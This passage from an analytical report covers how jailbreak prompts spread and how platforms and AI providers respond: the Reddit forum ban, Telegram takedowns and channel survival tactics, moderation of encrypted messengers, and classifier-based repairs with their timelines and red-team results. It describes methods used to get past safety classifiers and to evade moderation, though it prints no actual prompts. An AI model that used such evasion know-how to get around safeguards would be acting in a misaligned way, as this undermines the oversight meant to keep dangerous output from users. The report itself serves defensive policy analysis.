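Rule 8 seems an odd choice because it usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, and a prompt that jailbreaks ChatGPT does not interfere with Reddit. PiunikaWeb relays speculation that some prompts might affect Reddit's data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI, but offers no evidence. Reddit may also have banned the forum for conduct that the notice did not describe. RoboRhythms' blog post *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* offers the plausible interpretation that Reddit was deliberately applying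 its own policy rather than responding to an outside legal demand.

The stated reason for the ban was so general that it is largely unclear whether Reddit forbids jailbreak instructions in themselves. People on another forum could not tell from the ban which posts to avoid.

Even less is known about where the members went. PiunikaWeb wrote that Discord servers were "filling up with displaced Reddit users" and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which have no single operator who could remove them. It gave no numbers, and it published within hours of the ban, too soon to measure a lasting move.

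This makes the ban a weak test of displacement, the move of a removed community, or part of it, to another channel or service. Counting the members who moved would also give only part of the answer. In 2023, a few persistent accounts supplied a disproportionate share of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found. If the Reddit forum was similar, it matters much more whether a few dozen contributors carried on elsewhere than whether 200,000 readers did.

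### What Telegram's removals achieved

The evidence about Telegram is much better, although it concerns other illicit goods. The company resisted large-scale enforcement for years. After French authorities arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in 2024, it announced that it would give certain user data to law enforcement. Meaningful enforcement against criminal channels began only in February 2025, according to CyberInsider's account of research by the security company Check Point.

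Telegram blocked more than 43.5 million groups and channels in 2025, or about 119,000 a day, according to its own transparency data (The Hacker News, 2026). The rate rose to 140,000 a day in early 2026, with peaks above 500,000, according to *Telegram’s Record 43.5 million Channels Takedowns Fail to Stop Cybercriminals* (Oluka, 2026).

The total number of channels removed is a poor measure of success. It counts channels rather than the people behind them, so an operator who loses one channel and then three replacements adds four to the total. It also covers every kind of violation. Antipov (2026), reporting a study by Open Measures in *43,5 миллиона удаленных каналов*, attributes only "millions" of the removals to cybercrime.

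Open Measures looked for the effect on criminals in Telegram archives from 2024, 2025 and 2026, studying thousands of channels and groups with posts that appeared to offer stolen accounts, malware, forged documents and similar goods. Activity stayed roughly level through 2024 and much of 2025, then rose sharply in the autumn of 2025, during the largest wave of removals in Telegram's history. The 2026 sample contained about four times as many suspicious posts as the 2025 sample.

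In 2024 and 2025, operators disguised many of the prominent channels with names that resembled those of American political movements. By 2026, they had mostly changed the disguise, and more of the channels looked like cryptocurrency communities, investment groups or job boards. Some channels did not need to change, since five of the seven political-sounding ones that Antipov lists were still active when Open Measures did its research.

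The fourfold increase does not mean there were four times as many criminals, because automated accounts wrote some of the posts and an operator who expects to lose channels has a reason to advertise in more of them. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with a claim that the removals drove criminals off Telegram. Check Point's *Telegram’s Crackdown in 2026 and Why Cyber Criminals Are Still Winning* reaches the same conclusion, although the company sells protection against these criminals and so has a financial interest in the problem.

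### How stolen-data channels survive

Unlike those reports, *Stayin’ Alive*, a study for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, followed individual channels from start to finish. It covered channels that trade in stolen data, such as passwords and payment-card numbers. From August 2024 to August 2025, Marjanov, Tsuchiya and colleagues searched Telegram about every ten days, joined 1,521 channels and groups, and watched each one until it became unavailable.

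Of the 1,282 channels that offered stolen data themselves, 1,006 (79%) had gone inactive or been banned by the end of the study. The average channel was active for 35 weeks, but the shortest-lived tenth lasted less than a month and the longest-lived tenth about a year and a half.

Marjanov and colleagues had membership counts for 783 of the channels that disappeared, and 75% of these had their highest count in the last week of observation. The researchers conclude that these channels were still growing when Telegram suddenly banned them.

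Telegram's policy change was the strongest predictor of how long a channel survived. After the change, channels faced a significantly higher risk of a ban, and the same was true when the researchers included only channels they had observed from the beginning. Membership growth also fell when the press reported on the new enforcement in January 2025. Some members left and more left over the next few weeks, though the direct effect on growth was short-lived.

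Operators responded by setting up "gateway" channels, which contain no stolen data and exist mainly to link to channels that do. The team found 155 of them. A gateway is often a single message that the owner edits whenever the link changes. Telegram has less reason to ban a gateway, and members who know it can use it to find the new channel after the old one disappears. More than 91% of the links led to private channels, which do not appear in Telegram's search.

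Channels that a gateway linked to survived longer and gained an average of 25 members a day, compared with nine for other channels. Part of that difference could arise because the researchers noticed linked channels earlier, but over each channel's whole life, linked channels still gained ten members a day, compared with four for the others. The gateway may not be the only cause, since an operator who sets one up may also be better at running a channel. Marjanov and colleagues nevertheless recommend that Telegram concentrate on gateways, because removing one cuts the route to several other channels.

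Some operators also prepare a backup channel in case the main one is banned. One channel in the study had more than 2,000 members by January 2025. In February its owner opened a backup, which attracted just under a tenth of the main channel's membership. Telegram banned the main channel in June, and the backup took over its name and grew quickly. A month later Telegram banned the backup too, when it had just under 700 members, or 20% of its predecessor's peak. The researchers found no third channel and considered the community extinct.

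Other tactics are simpler. Among the 1,050 most recent channel descriptions, the researchers found 50 with odd spellings or special characters that hide telltale words, 53 with assurances to Telegram or its owner that the channel is legal, and 44 with claims of an educational, research or role-playing purpose. During the year, 180 channels changed their name or branding, one of them 18 times.

An earlier study, *DarkGram* (Saha Roy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2024), gives a more pessimistic picture of removal. It monitored 339 English-language channels with 23.8 million followers between February and May 2024. The channels shared stolen passwords, pirated software and films, hacking tools and fake social-media engagement. The study found that the people running them could move quickly to a new channel after a takedown and lose very few subscribers.

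The two studies' findings differ partly because they sampled different channels at different times. Saha Roy and colleagues chose channels with at least 10,000 followers, who were presumably somewhat loyal, and finished before Telegram's policy changed. Marjanov and colleagues included channels of any size and covered the period when replacement channels were also at risk of removal. It seems likely that a single takedown does little harm to a large, established channel, while repeated takedowns in quick succession do a lot of harm to a small one.

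For *DarkGram*, outside researchers also trained a classifier to recognise criminal posts, used it to find new channels on Telegram and Facebook, and reported them to Telegram and the affected organisations. Their reports led to the removal of 196 channels over nearly three months. A service that says it cannot find such channels could use similar methods, although a classifier for jailbreaks would need to be trained on examples of them.

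### How far this applies to jailbreaks

None of these studies measured the removal of jailbreak instructions. Marjanov and colleagues excluded channels that mainly offered tools or guides, a category that would include most jailbreak channels. The closest match in *DarkGram* is a group of 42 channels that shared hacking resources.

The same tactics should work easily for jailbreak channels, because gateways, backups and new names work for any content. Claiming an educational or research purpose would work better for jailbreaks than for stolen passwords, because it is sometimes true of jailbreaks. Services also have a clearer reason to ban stolen data, which is illegal to trade in many countries, so they would probably remove jailbreak channels less often than the figures above suggest.

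How much removing a channel affects its users depends on what it supplies. Stolen passwords and card numbers go out of date, so buyers need a steady supply, and many of the channels in the study sold subscriptions. Selling access to a wrapper is fairly similar, because customers who lose contact with the seller lose support and perhaps access. But someone who has saved the text of a jailbreak still has it after the channel is removed.

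People who share jailbreaks also have different motives from people who sell stolen data. Sellers have income to protect and will put effort into returning. The many people who share a single jailbreak may not bother to follow a community to a new address. The few committed members might, and they could be harder to discourage than sellers because they do it for interest or status rather than money. There is no good evidence on which effect is larger.

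### Fewer newcomers or less visibility

A takedown can do some good even if the community comes back. Links in old posts stop working, so people who are just curious may give up. A seller loses any orders in progress, as well as the subscriber count, archive and customer comments that made the channel look trustworthy.

Vladislav Belousov, an analyst at the Russian security company Kaspersky, argues that this has made it much harder for criminals to build a reliable business on Telegram, because they can no longer count on long-term stability. He sees the early stages of migration to other services. Kaspersky also found that channels were staying online longer than a couple of years earlier, which seems to contradict the shorter lives that Marjanov's team found after the policy change. Much of the difference comes from the periods studied. According to Security MEA's *Kaspersky Finds Telegram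 Crackdown Squeezes Cybercriminal Networks*, Kaspersky's finding is based on more than 800 blocked channels from 2021 to 2024, so it mostly predates the real enforcement.

Migration away from Telegram still looks limited. CyberInsider notes that the mass exodus some observers predicted after Durov's arrest had not happened by late 2024, and that later data also suggest limited migration. Criminals often return to the same service. Lawfare quotes the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis on an illicit marketplace that lost its Telegram channels and then posted new Telegram contact details.

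The main argument against removal is that it drives communities out of sight without ending them. A group can stay on Telegram but become much harder to watch, for example by keeping only a gateway public and moving everything else behind short-lived private links. Researchers already struggle to find these channels. Of 715 stolen-data channels that existed before mid-August 2024, only six appeared in three large general collections of Telegram channels. Some groups may also move to encrypted apps, where the service cannot read the posts.

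Visibility is more useful for jailbreaks than for most illicit goods, because the AI provider can use what it sees to fix its model. A bank that finds a stolen card number on Telegram can cancel only that card, but a provider that finds a working jailbreak on a public forum can block it for everyone who has copied it. Members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak posted their discoveries where any AI company could read them. If the most skilled of them now post in a private server, the provider may learn of new jailbreaks weeks or months later.

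The case for removal is therefore strongest for channels that sell jailbreaks or wrappers, and for prompts aimed at producing child sexual abuse material. Sellers rely on their reputation and on being easy to find, so a takedown hurts them considerably. The AI provider loses little information because sellers already hide their best instructions from outsiders. The case is weaker for open forums where people post jailbreaks for free. Removing one may keep some beginners away, but the provider loses a place to look for new jailbreaks.

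## What can be moderated when the service cannot read the messages

Signal and WhatsApp cannot search group messages for jailbreak instructions, because only the members hold the encryption keys. The companies can act on messages that members report and on information that the encryption does not cover, and they can build limits into the app. They could also make the app check each message on the sender's phone before encrypting it, but this is far more controversial.

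### Reports by members and message franking

A member who reports a group sends the company readable copies of some of the group's messages. Under WhatsApp's terms, the company receives the most recent messages from the reported user or group, along with information about the reporter's recent contact with that user. Gizmodo's *WhatsApp moderators can read your messages* (2021) reported that moderators could see the last five messages in a thread. A jailbreak posted in the morning can easily fall outside those five if members have been discussing it since.

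*One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023), a paper on messaging between different services, describes user reporting as the most effective way to moderate at scale, but users can report a harmful message only after receiving it. Reporting also achieves less on Signal, where, according to Wang and colleagues, several reports against an account trigger a "humanity check", which helps against automated spam but does little against a person who shares jailbreaks.

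A company that cannot read the original conversation also has trouble telling whether a report is genuine. People often submit screenshots, and a forger can fake a conversation by copying someone's username and picture.

Message franking, a cryptographic proof that a reported message was really sent, solves this problem. Facebook was the first to use it, as Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, recount. It works in four steps:

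1. The sender's app calculates a "commitment" from the message and sends it along with the encrypted text. Nobody can work out the message from the commitment, and nobody can later make the commitment fit a different message.
2. The server, which cannot read the message, adds a tag to the commitment that only the server can produce.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and rejects it if it does not match the commitment.
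4. If the recipient reports the message, the app submits the text, the key that opens the commitment and the server's tag. The company checks that the tag is its own and that the commitment fits the text.

The company learns the content and sender of a reported message, while unreported messages stay confidential. Franking is meant to prevent people from reporting a message the other person did not send, or sending one the recipient cannot report. A flaw in Facebook's first design made it possible to send unreportable messages, but researchers have since proved stronger designs secure. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a review of moderation in encrypted systems, adds that franking lets people who report illegal material show that they received it and did not originate it. It also notes that not all encrypted services offer franking.

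Ordinary franking verifies one message at a time, so a dishonest reporter can leave out the messages around it. If a member asks for a jailbreak to test her company's chatbot and another member posts one, a report that contains only the reply makes the person who helped her look like a distributor. Namavari and Ristenpart propose having the server keep just two counters per member, one for messages sent and one for messages received, and include the counts in its tags. A reviewer can then see the order of the reported messages and how many are missing, but not what the missing ones said.

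Even a complete and verified report does not prove that a text works as a jailbreak or breaks the service's rules. Proof of who sent the text matters much more to the messaging service, which may want to ban the sender, than to the AI provider, which can test the text on its own model.

### Limits on forwarding and group size

A service can slow the spread of messages without reading them. The app can count how many times a message has been passed on with the forward button and restrict further forwarding when the count gets high. It can also limit how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. Caps on group size limit how many people a single post can reach.

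Forwarding limits do not suit jailbreak instructions well. Anyone who copies the text into a new message resets the count, and people already copy and paste jailbreaks to use them. Even a limit of five chats at a time would let someone forward a message to more than 5,000 people if the chats were full WhatsApp groups. *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* also raises the question of whether a forwarding limit would still work if a message could pass from Signal to WhatsApp and then to Telegram.

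There appears to be no public evidence on how well either kind of limit works against prompts or guides. Forwarding limits are probably more useful against rumours, which people pass on impulsively, than against instructions that people want enough to copy by hand.

### Metadata and group names

Metadata is the information around a message, such as who sent it, to whom and when. End-to-end encrypted apps generally do not encrypt it, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024). WhatsApp reportedly uses it to look for misuse that nobody has flagged. *WhatsApp end-to-end encrypted messages aren't that private after all* (2021) describes software that assembled a queue of cases for human reviewers, using users' phone numbers, device details, linked Facebook and Instagram accounts, and the names and profile images of their groups.

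Signal has much less information to use for moderation, because it keeps no record of a group's members or title. ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* reports that Signal intentionally gathers far less metadata than WhatsApp, which can be ordered to tell the authorities in real time whom a particular person is messaging.

Metadata is most useful for detecting misuse that produces an unusual pattern. Child Safety in Europe's *Enabling Child Sexual Abuse Detection in E2EE Spaces* (2025), a campaign paper, calls metadata analysis "already standard for spam and scams". A spammer's account, for instance, contacts many strangers who never reply. But a jailbreak group probably looks like any other hobby group, where a few people post long messages and the rest read them.

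A group's name or picture can reveal its purpose even when the service cannot read its messages. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the British regulator Ofcom finalised guidance that lets platforms judge an entire encrypted group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a police report. The guidance concerns child sexual abuse material, and Ofcom acknowledged that this enforcement "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". The method would be less reliable for jailbreaks, because organisers can choose a bland title and a search by name would also catch security researchers, as it does on Telegram.

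Metadata could be more useful once a service has identified one jailbreak group. If the service removes that group and a new one appears a day later with most of the same members, the overlap alone suggests that the group has re-formed. WhatsApp could in principle make this comparison, but Signal could not. The comparison would also flag members who had joined the original group only out of curiosity.

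Little is known about how well any of this works. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on moderating encrypted services, found that 33% of the papers relied mainly on user reports and 14% analysed metadata, not counting work on inspecting traffic inside a network. It called for studies that measure how accurate and effective both methods are.

### Client-side scanning

Client-side scanning means checking a message on the user's device before the app encrypts it. The check needs the readable message and either a list of forbidden items or a classifier. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, argues for a version that blocks files without reporting them. Its paper *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) describes how the phone would calculate a "hash", or digital fingerprint, of each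 file and compare it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. The app would refuse to send a file that matched and would encrypt any other file as usual, so the company would never see either. Other designs would also notify the company or the authorities of a match.

The hashes used for this are "perceptual", meaning they stay nearly the same when someone resizes or re-encodes a picture. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues explain in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), an influential critique of client-side scanning, that the method finds only files that closely match ones already on the list. This is still valuable for abuse images because the same pictures circulate for years.

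Jailbreak text is much harder to match. A filter could block exact copies of a prompt or file, and a looser one could also catch copies with a few changed words. But a user can paraphrase or translate a prompt and keep the idea, and people already reword prompts to get around patches. Blocking links to known guides might work better, but only until someone uploads the guide to a new address.

The usual way to recognise new text is machine learning, which Abelson and colleagues regard as generally the best way to filter it. The classifier would have to run on users' phones, including those of jailbreak writers, who are practised at getting text past classifiers. They could test versions on their own phones until one got through, and then share it.

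The images and jailbreak texts also differ legally. At least two people review each image before the IWF adds it to its list, and possessing such an image is an offence in many countries whatever the owner's purpose. The text of a jailbreak may appear in a research paper, a news article or an AI provider's own test set, so even a perfect match would not show whether the sender was doing anything wrong.

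Regulators have been cautious about requiring platforms to scan for more than images. According to Martin, Ofcom dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting images of child sexual abuse. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reported that a draft of the EU's proposed law on child sexual abuse material limited required scanning to images and web links, after earlier drafts had included text and audio. Regulators would presumably doubt a jailbreak detector even more than a fraud detector, because fraud is a more familiar problem and has identifiable victims.

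### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alarms

A classifier that looks accurate in a test can still be nearly useless when what it detects is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people send 1 billion messages a day on a service and 1,000 of them contain jailbreak instructions. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 messages correctly and about 1 million wrongly each day.

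| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak instructions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other messages | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |
| All messages | 1,000,899 | 998,999,101 | 1,000,000,000 |

Of about 1 million flags, 900 are correct, or fewer than one in 1,000. At 30 seconds per flag, the service would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days to find those 900 messages. To make half of the flags correct, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 1.1 million.

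Counting flags by group would help. Suppose the jailbreak messages are in 100 groups, with ten in each, and the other messages are in 10 million groups, with 100 in each. If the service looks only at groups with three or more flags, it finds nearly all of the 100 jailbreak groups. If the errors are random, it also selects about 1,500 groups without jailbreak messages, so roughly one selected group in 16 contains them. But the errors would not be random, because a group of security researchers or professional prompt writers would set off the detector repeatedly.

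The real share of forbidden material can be even lower than in the example. EDRi's *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages* (2026), a campaign letter from a network of digital rights groups, cites European Commission data in which only 0.000002735% of scanned content was illegal, or about one item in 37 million. According to the letter, the technology was wrong 13% to 20% of the time. This most likely refers to the share of flags that were wrong, because a tool that was wrong about 13% of everything it scanned would be unusable. If so, it wrongly flagged fewer than one item in 100 million, a rate at least 100,000 times lower than that of the detector in the example. A classifier for jailbreaks seems unlikely to come close to that, because jailbreaks consist mostly of ordinary language.

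A correct flag can also lead to the wrong person. In 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because hijackers had used innocent people's accounts to post abuse material, which automated systems then flagged. Vera Wilde writes in Internet Policy Review (*Chat control proposes one law for two problems*) that a prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it, and only 13 prosecutors handle this work. With jailbreaks, the innocent people flagged would often be researchers.

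### The dispute over scanning on the device

Child-protection bodies argue that encryption without any scanning lets known abuse images circulate. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) says the person in an image suffers again each time someone shares it. It also says that Meta's reports of abuse material fell by around 40%, or 6.9 million, in the year after the company introduced end-to-end encryption on Messenger in December 2023. The IWF attributes the fall to weaker detection, since there is no evidence that abuse declined.

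These bodies also deny that scanning has to weaken encryption. The IWF compares scanning to what encrypted apps already do before sending a message, such as checking for malware or generating link previews. Levy and Robinson accept in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) that a badly designed safety system could be catastrophic for users, but they do not believe this is inevitable.

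Cryptographers reply that encrypting a message makes little difference if software has already searched it. Abelson and colleagues call client-side scanning a form of bulk interception. They reject the comparison with malware checks because antivirus software protects the user, while this software works against them. They also argue that only a policy decision would keep the list of targets from growing. Once the software was on every phone, an update could extend it from images to text, and users could not easily verify what it searched for.

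The two sides are partly discussing different systems. The IWF's version covers only known images and reports nobody, which removes much of the danger of false accusations. Abelson and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that would report matches to the authorities. But their argument about a growing list applies to both, since a tool that silently blocks files could also block lawful ones. The IWF's claim that its method is "proven" is too strong, because its main example of the full technique is a system that Apple announced in 2021 and never launched.

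Supporters and critics of client-side scanning also disagree about whether it exposes the phone to attack. An open letter by academics compared it to spyware that gives adversaries easy access to a device. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* calls this "completely false and misleading" and says there is no technical connection between scanning and such access. The Centre is right that comparing hashes does not by itself give anyone access. Abelson and colleagues argue more carefully that most devices already have vulnerabilities, so an intruder could take over the scanning software and use it to search the owner's files.

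Scientists have continued to object as the EU has debated its law. A letter that Alec Muffett quoted on his blog in 2025 argued that no filter could detect known and new abuse material among hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy. Nearly 600 scientists had signed another letter by December 2026, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, a press release by Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators had by then provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of the law.

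The child-protection bodies' arguments are based on fixed files that are illegal to possess and on the harm to victims whenever someone shares those files. None of these arguments depends on scanning for jailbreaks, and most would not support it. A scanner for jailbreak text would be close to the expansion that the cryptographers warn about, because it would search private writing for material that is often lawful.

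### Groups in which everyone wants the content

Without scanning, a service depends mostly on reports, and members of a jailbreak group have little reason to make them. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that even among people who have experienced harassment, 47% choose not to report the harasser. A jailbreak group may not have harmed anyone, and any victims are outside the conversation and may never learn of it. A member who reported the group would also lose a source of jailbreaks and might draw attention to their own messages.

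Some members of jailbreak groups may still make reports. A buyer may want revenge after paying for a jailbreak that does not work, and a member may be alarmed when someone asks about explosives. These reports could be valuable, but a service cannot count on them, and a lack of reports may only mean that a group's members are satisfied.

If no member of a group reports its messages, a researcher or police officer can join, save the full text of a jailbreak and record when it appeared. An AI provider can then test the jailbreak. On a service with franking, the researcher or officer can also send the messaging company a verifiable report.

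The closest evidence comes from child protection. According to the IWF, the CyberPeace Foundation found more than 100 instances of child abuse material in 29 WhatsApp groups in 2020. The study shows that outsiders can document what circulates in encrypted groups, even though WhatsApp cannot read the messages. It does not show how common such groups are, because investigators tend to choose groups that already look suspicious.

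How easily an infiltrator can join a group depends largely on how it recruits. A group that posts its invitation link publicly and accepts hundreds of strangers cannot vet them all, but ten people who know one another can check each newcomer and might require a working jailbreak of the newcomer's own. An infiltrator would then have to either leave or help spread the instructions. Researchers may also need an ethics board's approval to deceive the members, and police may need legal authorisation.

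Once inside, an infiltrator also has to decide whether to report the group to the messaging service. Reporting may get the group removed, but the members will probably regroup and become more suspicious of newcomers. Passing each new jailbreak to the AI provider without reporting the group preserves the source for longer, although the group can go on sharing jailbreaks. Infiltration takes too much work to cover more than a small share of groups, but it exposes only the members of the groups that investigators choose. In this way it resembles the targeted searches that more than 400 scientists recommended over general scanning, according to heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control*.

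## How AI providers repair a model after a jailbreak spreads

The quickest way to patch a hosted model is usually to change a safety classifier rather than the model itself. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its trained refusals are often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier can be much smaller, and the provider can replace it far more often.

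### The steps of a repair

The provider first has to find out that the jailbreak exists, which it may do through a report or its own records. Anthropic runs a second set of classifiers over stored conversations. These can be slower and more accurate than the classifiers that check a conversation as it happens, but they find a harmful answer only after the user has received it.

Next, the provider reproduces the jailbreak to see whether it works and on which kinds of question. A prompt from a log usually contains both the jailbreak and a forbidden question. Piet and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to separate the two. The system then combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other questions, each about a different kind of harm, and counts how many get a harmful answer. If five or more do, the text is probably a universal jailbreak. The test misses jailbreaks that work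 for only a few kinds of harm, so a provider would need another way to find them.

The provider also needs to know which safeguard failed. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, the company switched some off so the testers could examine the others separately.

A provider's response depends partly on how far the jailbreak has spread. Anthropic says it considers the jailbreak's public availability and quality, the resources each possible fix requires and the effect on legitimate users.

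The provider then needs more examples, because a classifier trained on a single jailbreak may block little else. A language model can write variations on the original, which researchers call jailbreak proliferation. In the *Rapid Response* experiments (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), the language model first summarised how an example worked, then applied the same approach to other forbidden requests. It made 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak.

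The provider trains the classifier on variations of the jailbreak together with harmless requests, so it learns to tell them apart. It then tests how many jailbreaks the new version stops and how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake. If the results are acceptable, the provider replaces the old classifier with the new one.

The provider can also ban the accounts that used the jailbreak. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that someone seeking help with a biological or chemical weapon would probably need repeated advice on many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would slow them down. Bans have less effect on customers of a wrapper, who do not need an account with the provider.

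A stolen key is especially valuable if it belongs to one of the vetted organisations that Anthropic exempts from some of its classifiers, because the thief would not have to get past those classifiers. Anthropic therefore pays outside firms to look for leaked keys on black markets. It also reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on for an exempt organisation if it sees signs of misuse.

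### Which steps are slow

In May 2025, Anthropic published some of the few available figures on how long these steps take. The last row of the table comes from Piet and colleagues.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Training a new classifier on variations of the jailbreak | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Evaluating it | 1 to 2 hours |
| Deploying it | Sometimes days |
| Adjusting the existing classifiers, from start to finish | Often 1 to 10 days |
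| Developing a new kind of defence | Weeks to months |
| Updating the model's own refusals | Often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks |

Training and evaluation together take less than three hours, so most of a ten-day repair is other work. Anthropic gives no separate times for noticing a jailbreak or reproducing it. Repair time is also counted only from when the provider learns of the jailbreak, which may be long after a private group began using it.

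A more recent repair took up to three weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. This led the US government to restrict the model on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company was also reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon during that time, so the technical work may have taken much less time.

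Updates are not always confirmed to work. After the UK AI Security Institute reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI changed its safeguards several times. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how well the final safeguards worked.

Some of the effective prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 stayed online for over 240 days. That figure measures how long people could copy the prompts, and a prompt can stay online after a patch has made it useless. Repairs have probably become faster since then, but it is hard to say by how much because no provider seems to publish regular figures on the time from report to fix.

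Whether ten days is fast enough depends on what the user is trying to do. Anthropic assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, in which case a repair could interrupt the project. It acknowledges that such a person might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that a provider should not rely on rapid repair alone if a single answer can cause serious harm.

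### Blocking many jailbreaks after seeing one

Peng and colleagues tested how much a provider could learn from very few examples. They used six known types of jailbreak and three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and one from Mistral. Each model had a safety classifier that checked the user's input. They gave the defence one successful example of each type, from which it generated variations, and then tested it on new jailbreaks of the same types.

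Of the five methods tested, retraining the classifier on the variations worked best. It cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same type by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of each type, such as the same approach with a different encoding, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15. These versions were meant to imitate how people adapt a jailbreak after a patch.

When the classifier was retrained only on the original examples, the average success rate across both sets of jailbreaks was 12%. Adding the full set of variations to the training data lowered it to about 1.3%. A simpler method, which filtered prompts by matching patterns in the text, worked well on jailbreaks like the examples but much less well on altered ones.

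The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. The researchers acknowledge that their test may slightly understate the increase, because they trained and tested the classifier on harmless requests from the same collection of conversations.

Anthropic later tried the technique on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while testing its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half, where the success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

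This is a more realistic test, because people wrote the later prompts without knowing which earlier ones Anthropic would use for training. But the new classifier did not exist yet, so they could not adapt to it. After a real patch, people can see that their jailbreak has stopped working and look for prompts that still work. Peng and colleagues note that attackers who know how the repair method works might design jailbreaks to exploit its weaknesses.

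### How quickly a classifier goes out of date

A provider has to keep updating its classifiers even when it has no particular jailbreak to fix. Piet and colleagues measured this with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and tested it on the following nine months.

At first, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. By the end it missed 5.5%, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000. The researchers then retrained it every week, treating its own decisions about the previous week's prompts as correct. It then missed only 0.3% over the whole period, the same rate as when it learned from correct labels.

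Retraining a detector on its own mistakes could easily make it worse, but this one avoided that because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to recognise most new ones by their resemblance to older ones. However, when the researchers started with only one week of correctly labelled data and retrained the detector monthly, it did hardly better than one they never updated.

The retrained detector also missed most jailbreaks of an unfamiliar kind. The researchers tested it on prompts from two automated methods that produce text unlike anything in the 2023 data. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. The system that tests suspected jailbreaks with ten different questions caught 51% and 79%, because it checks what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. That system made more errors than the detector on ordinary jailbreaks, so the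 researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could then add the new examples to the detector's training data.

The data may change slowly partly because of how the team assembled it. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks reuse just 76 texts from a website where users voted on jailbreaks, each time with a different forbidden question, so the detector had often seen the same jailbreak before. The study also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it, which would be a poor assumption about a busy jailbreak server.

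### How hard the strongest classifiers are to break

A provider has fewer jailbreaks to repair if its safeguards are hard to break. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic improved its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier system checked questions and answers separately, so attackers could get past it by disguising an answer to look harmless when read without the question. The new classifiers check each answer together with its question.

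To save computing power, the final system first runs a very lightweight check of the model's internal activity on every conversation, then passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. It combines the scores from both to decide whether to block the answer.

Anthropic invited people to break each version and gave them eight target questions about such weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They counted it as universal only if it got the model to answer all eight.

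| Version | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost relative to the earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 | 100% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5% |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. The first published version of these classifiers refused 0.38%.

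The final system clearly costs less to run, but it is less certain that it is stronger than the previous version, which used two classifiers in sequence. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce one or two high-risk jailbreaks, so finding one is not much evidence of improvement. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the previous version, with considerable effort and automated tools, and similar work might also break the final system.

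Results also differ greatly between providers. The UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. Results differ between subjects too. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took testers about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have focused most of their effort on a few dangerous subjects, so a jailbreak for writing scam messages may get much less attention than one for making a pathogen.

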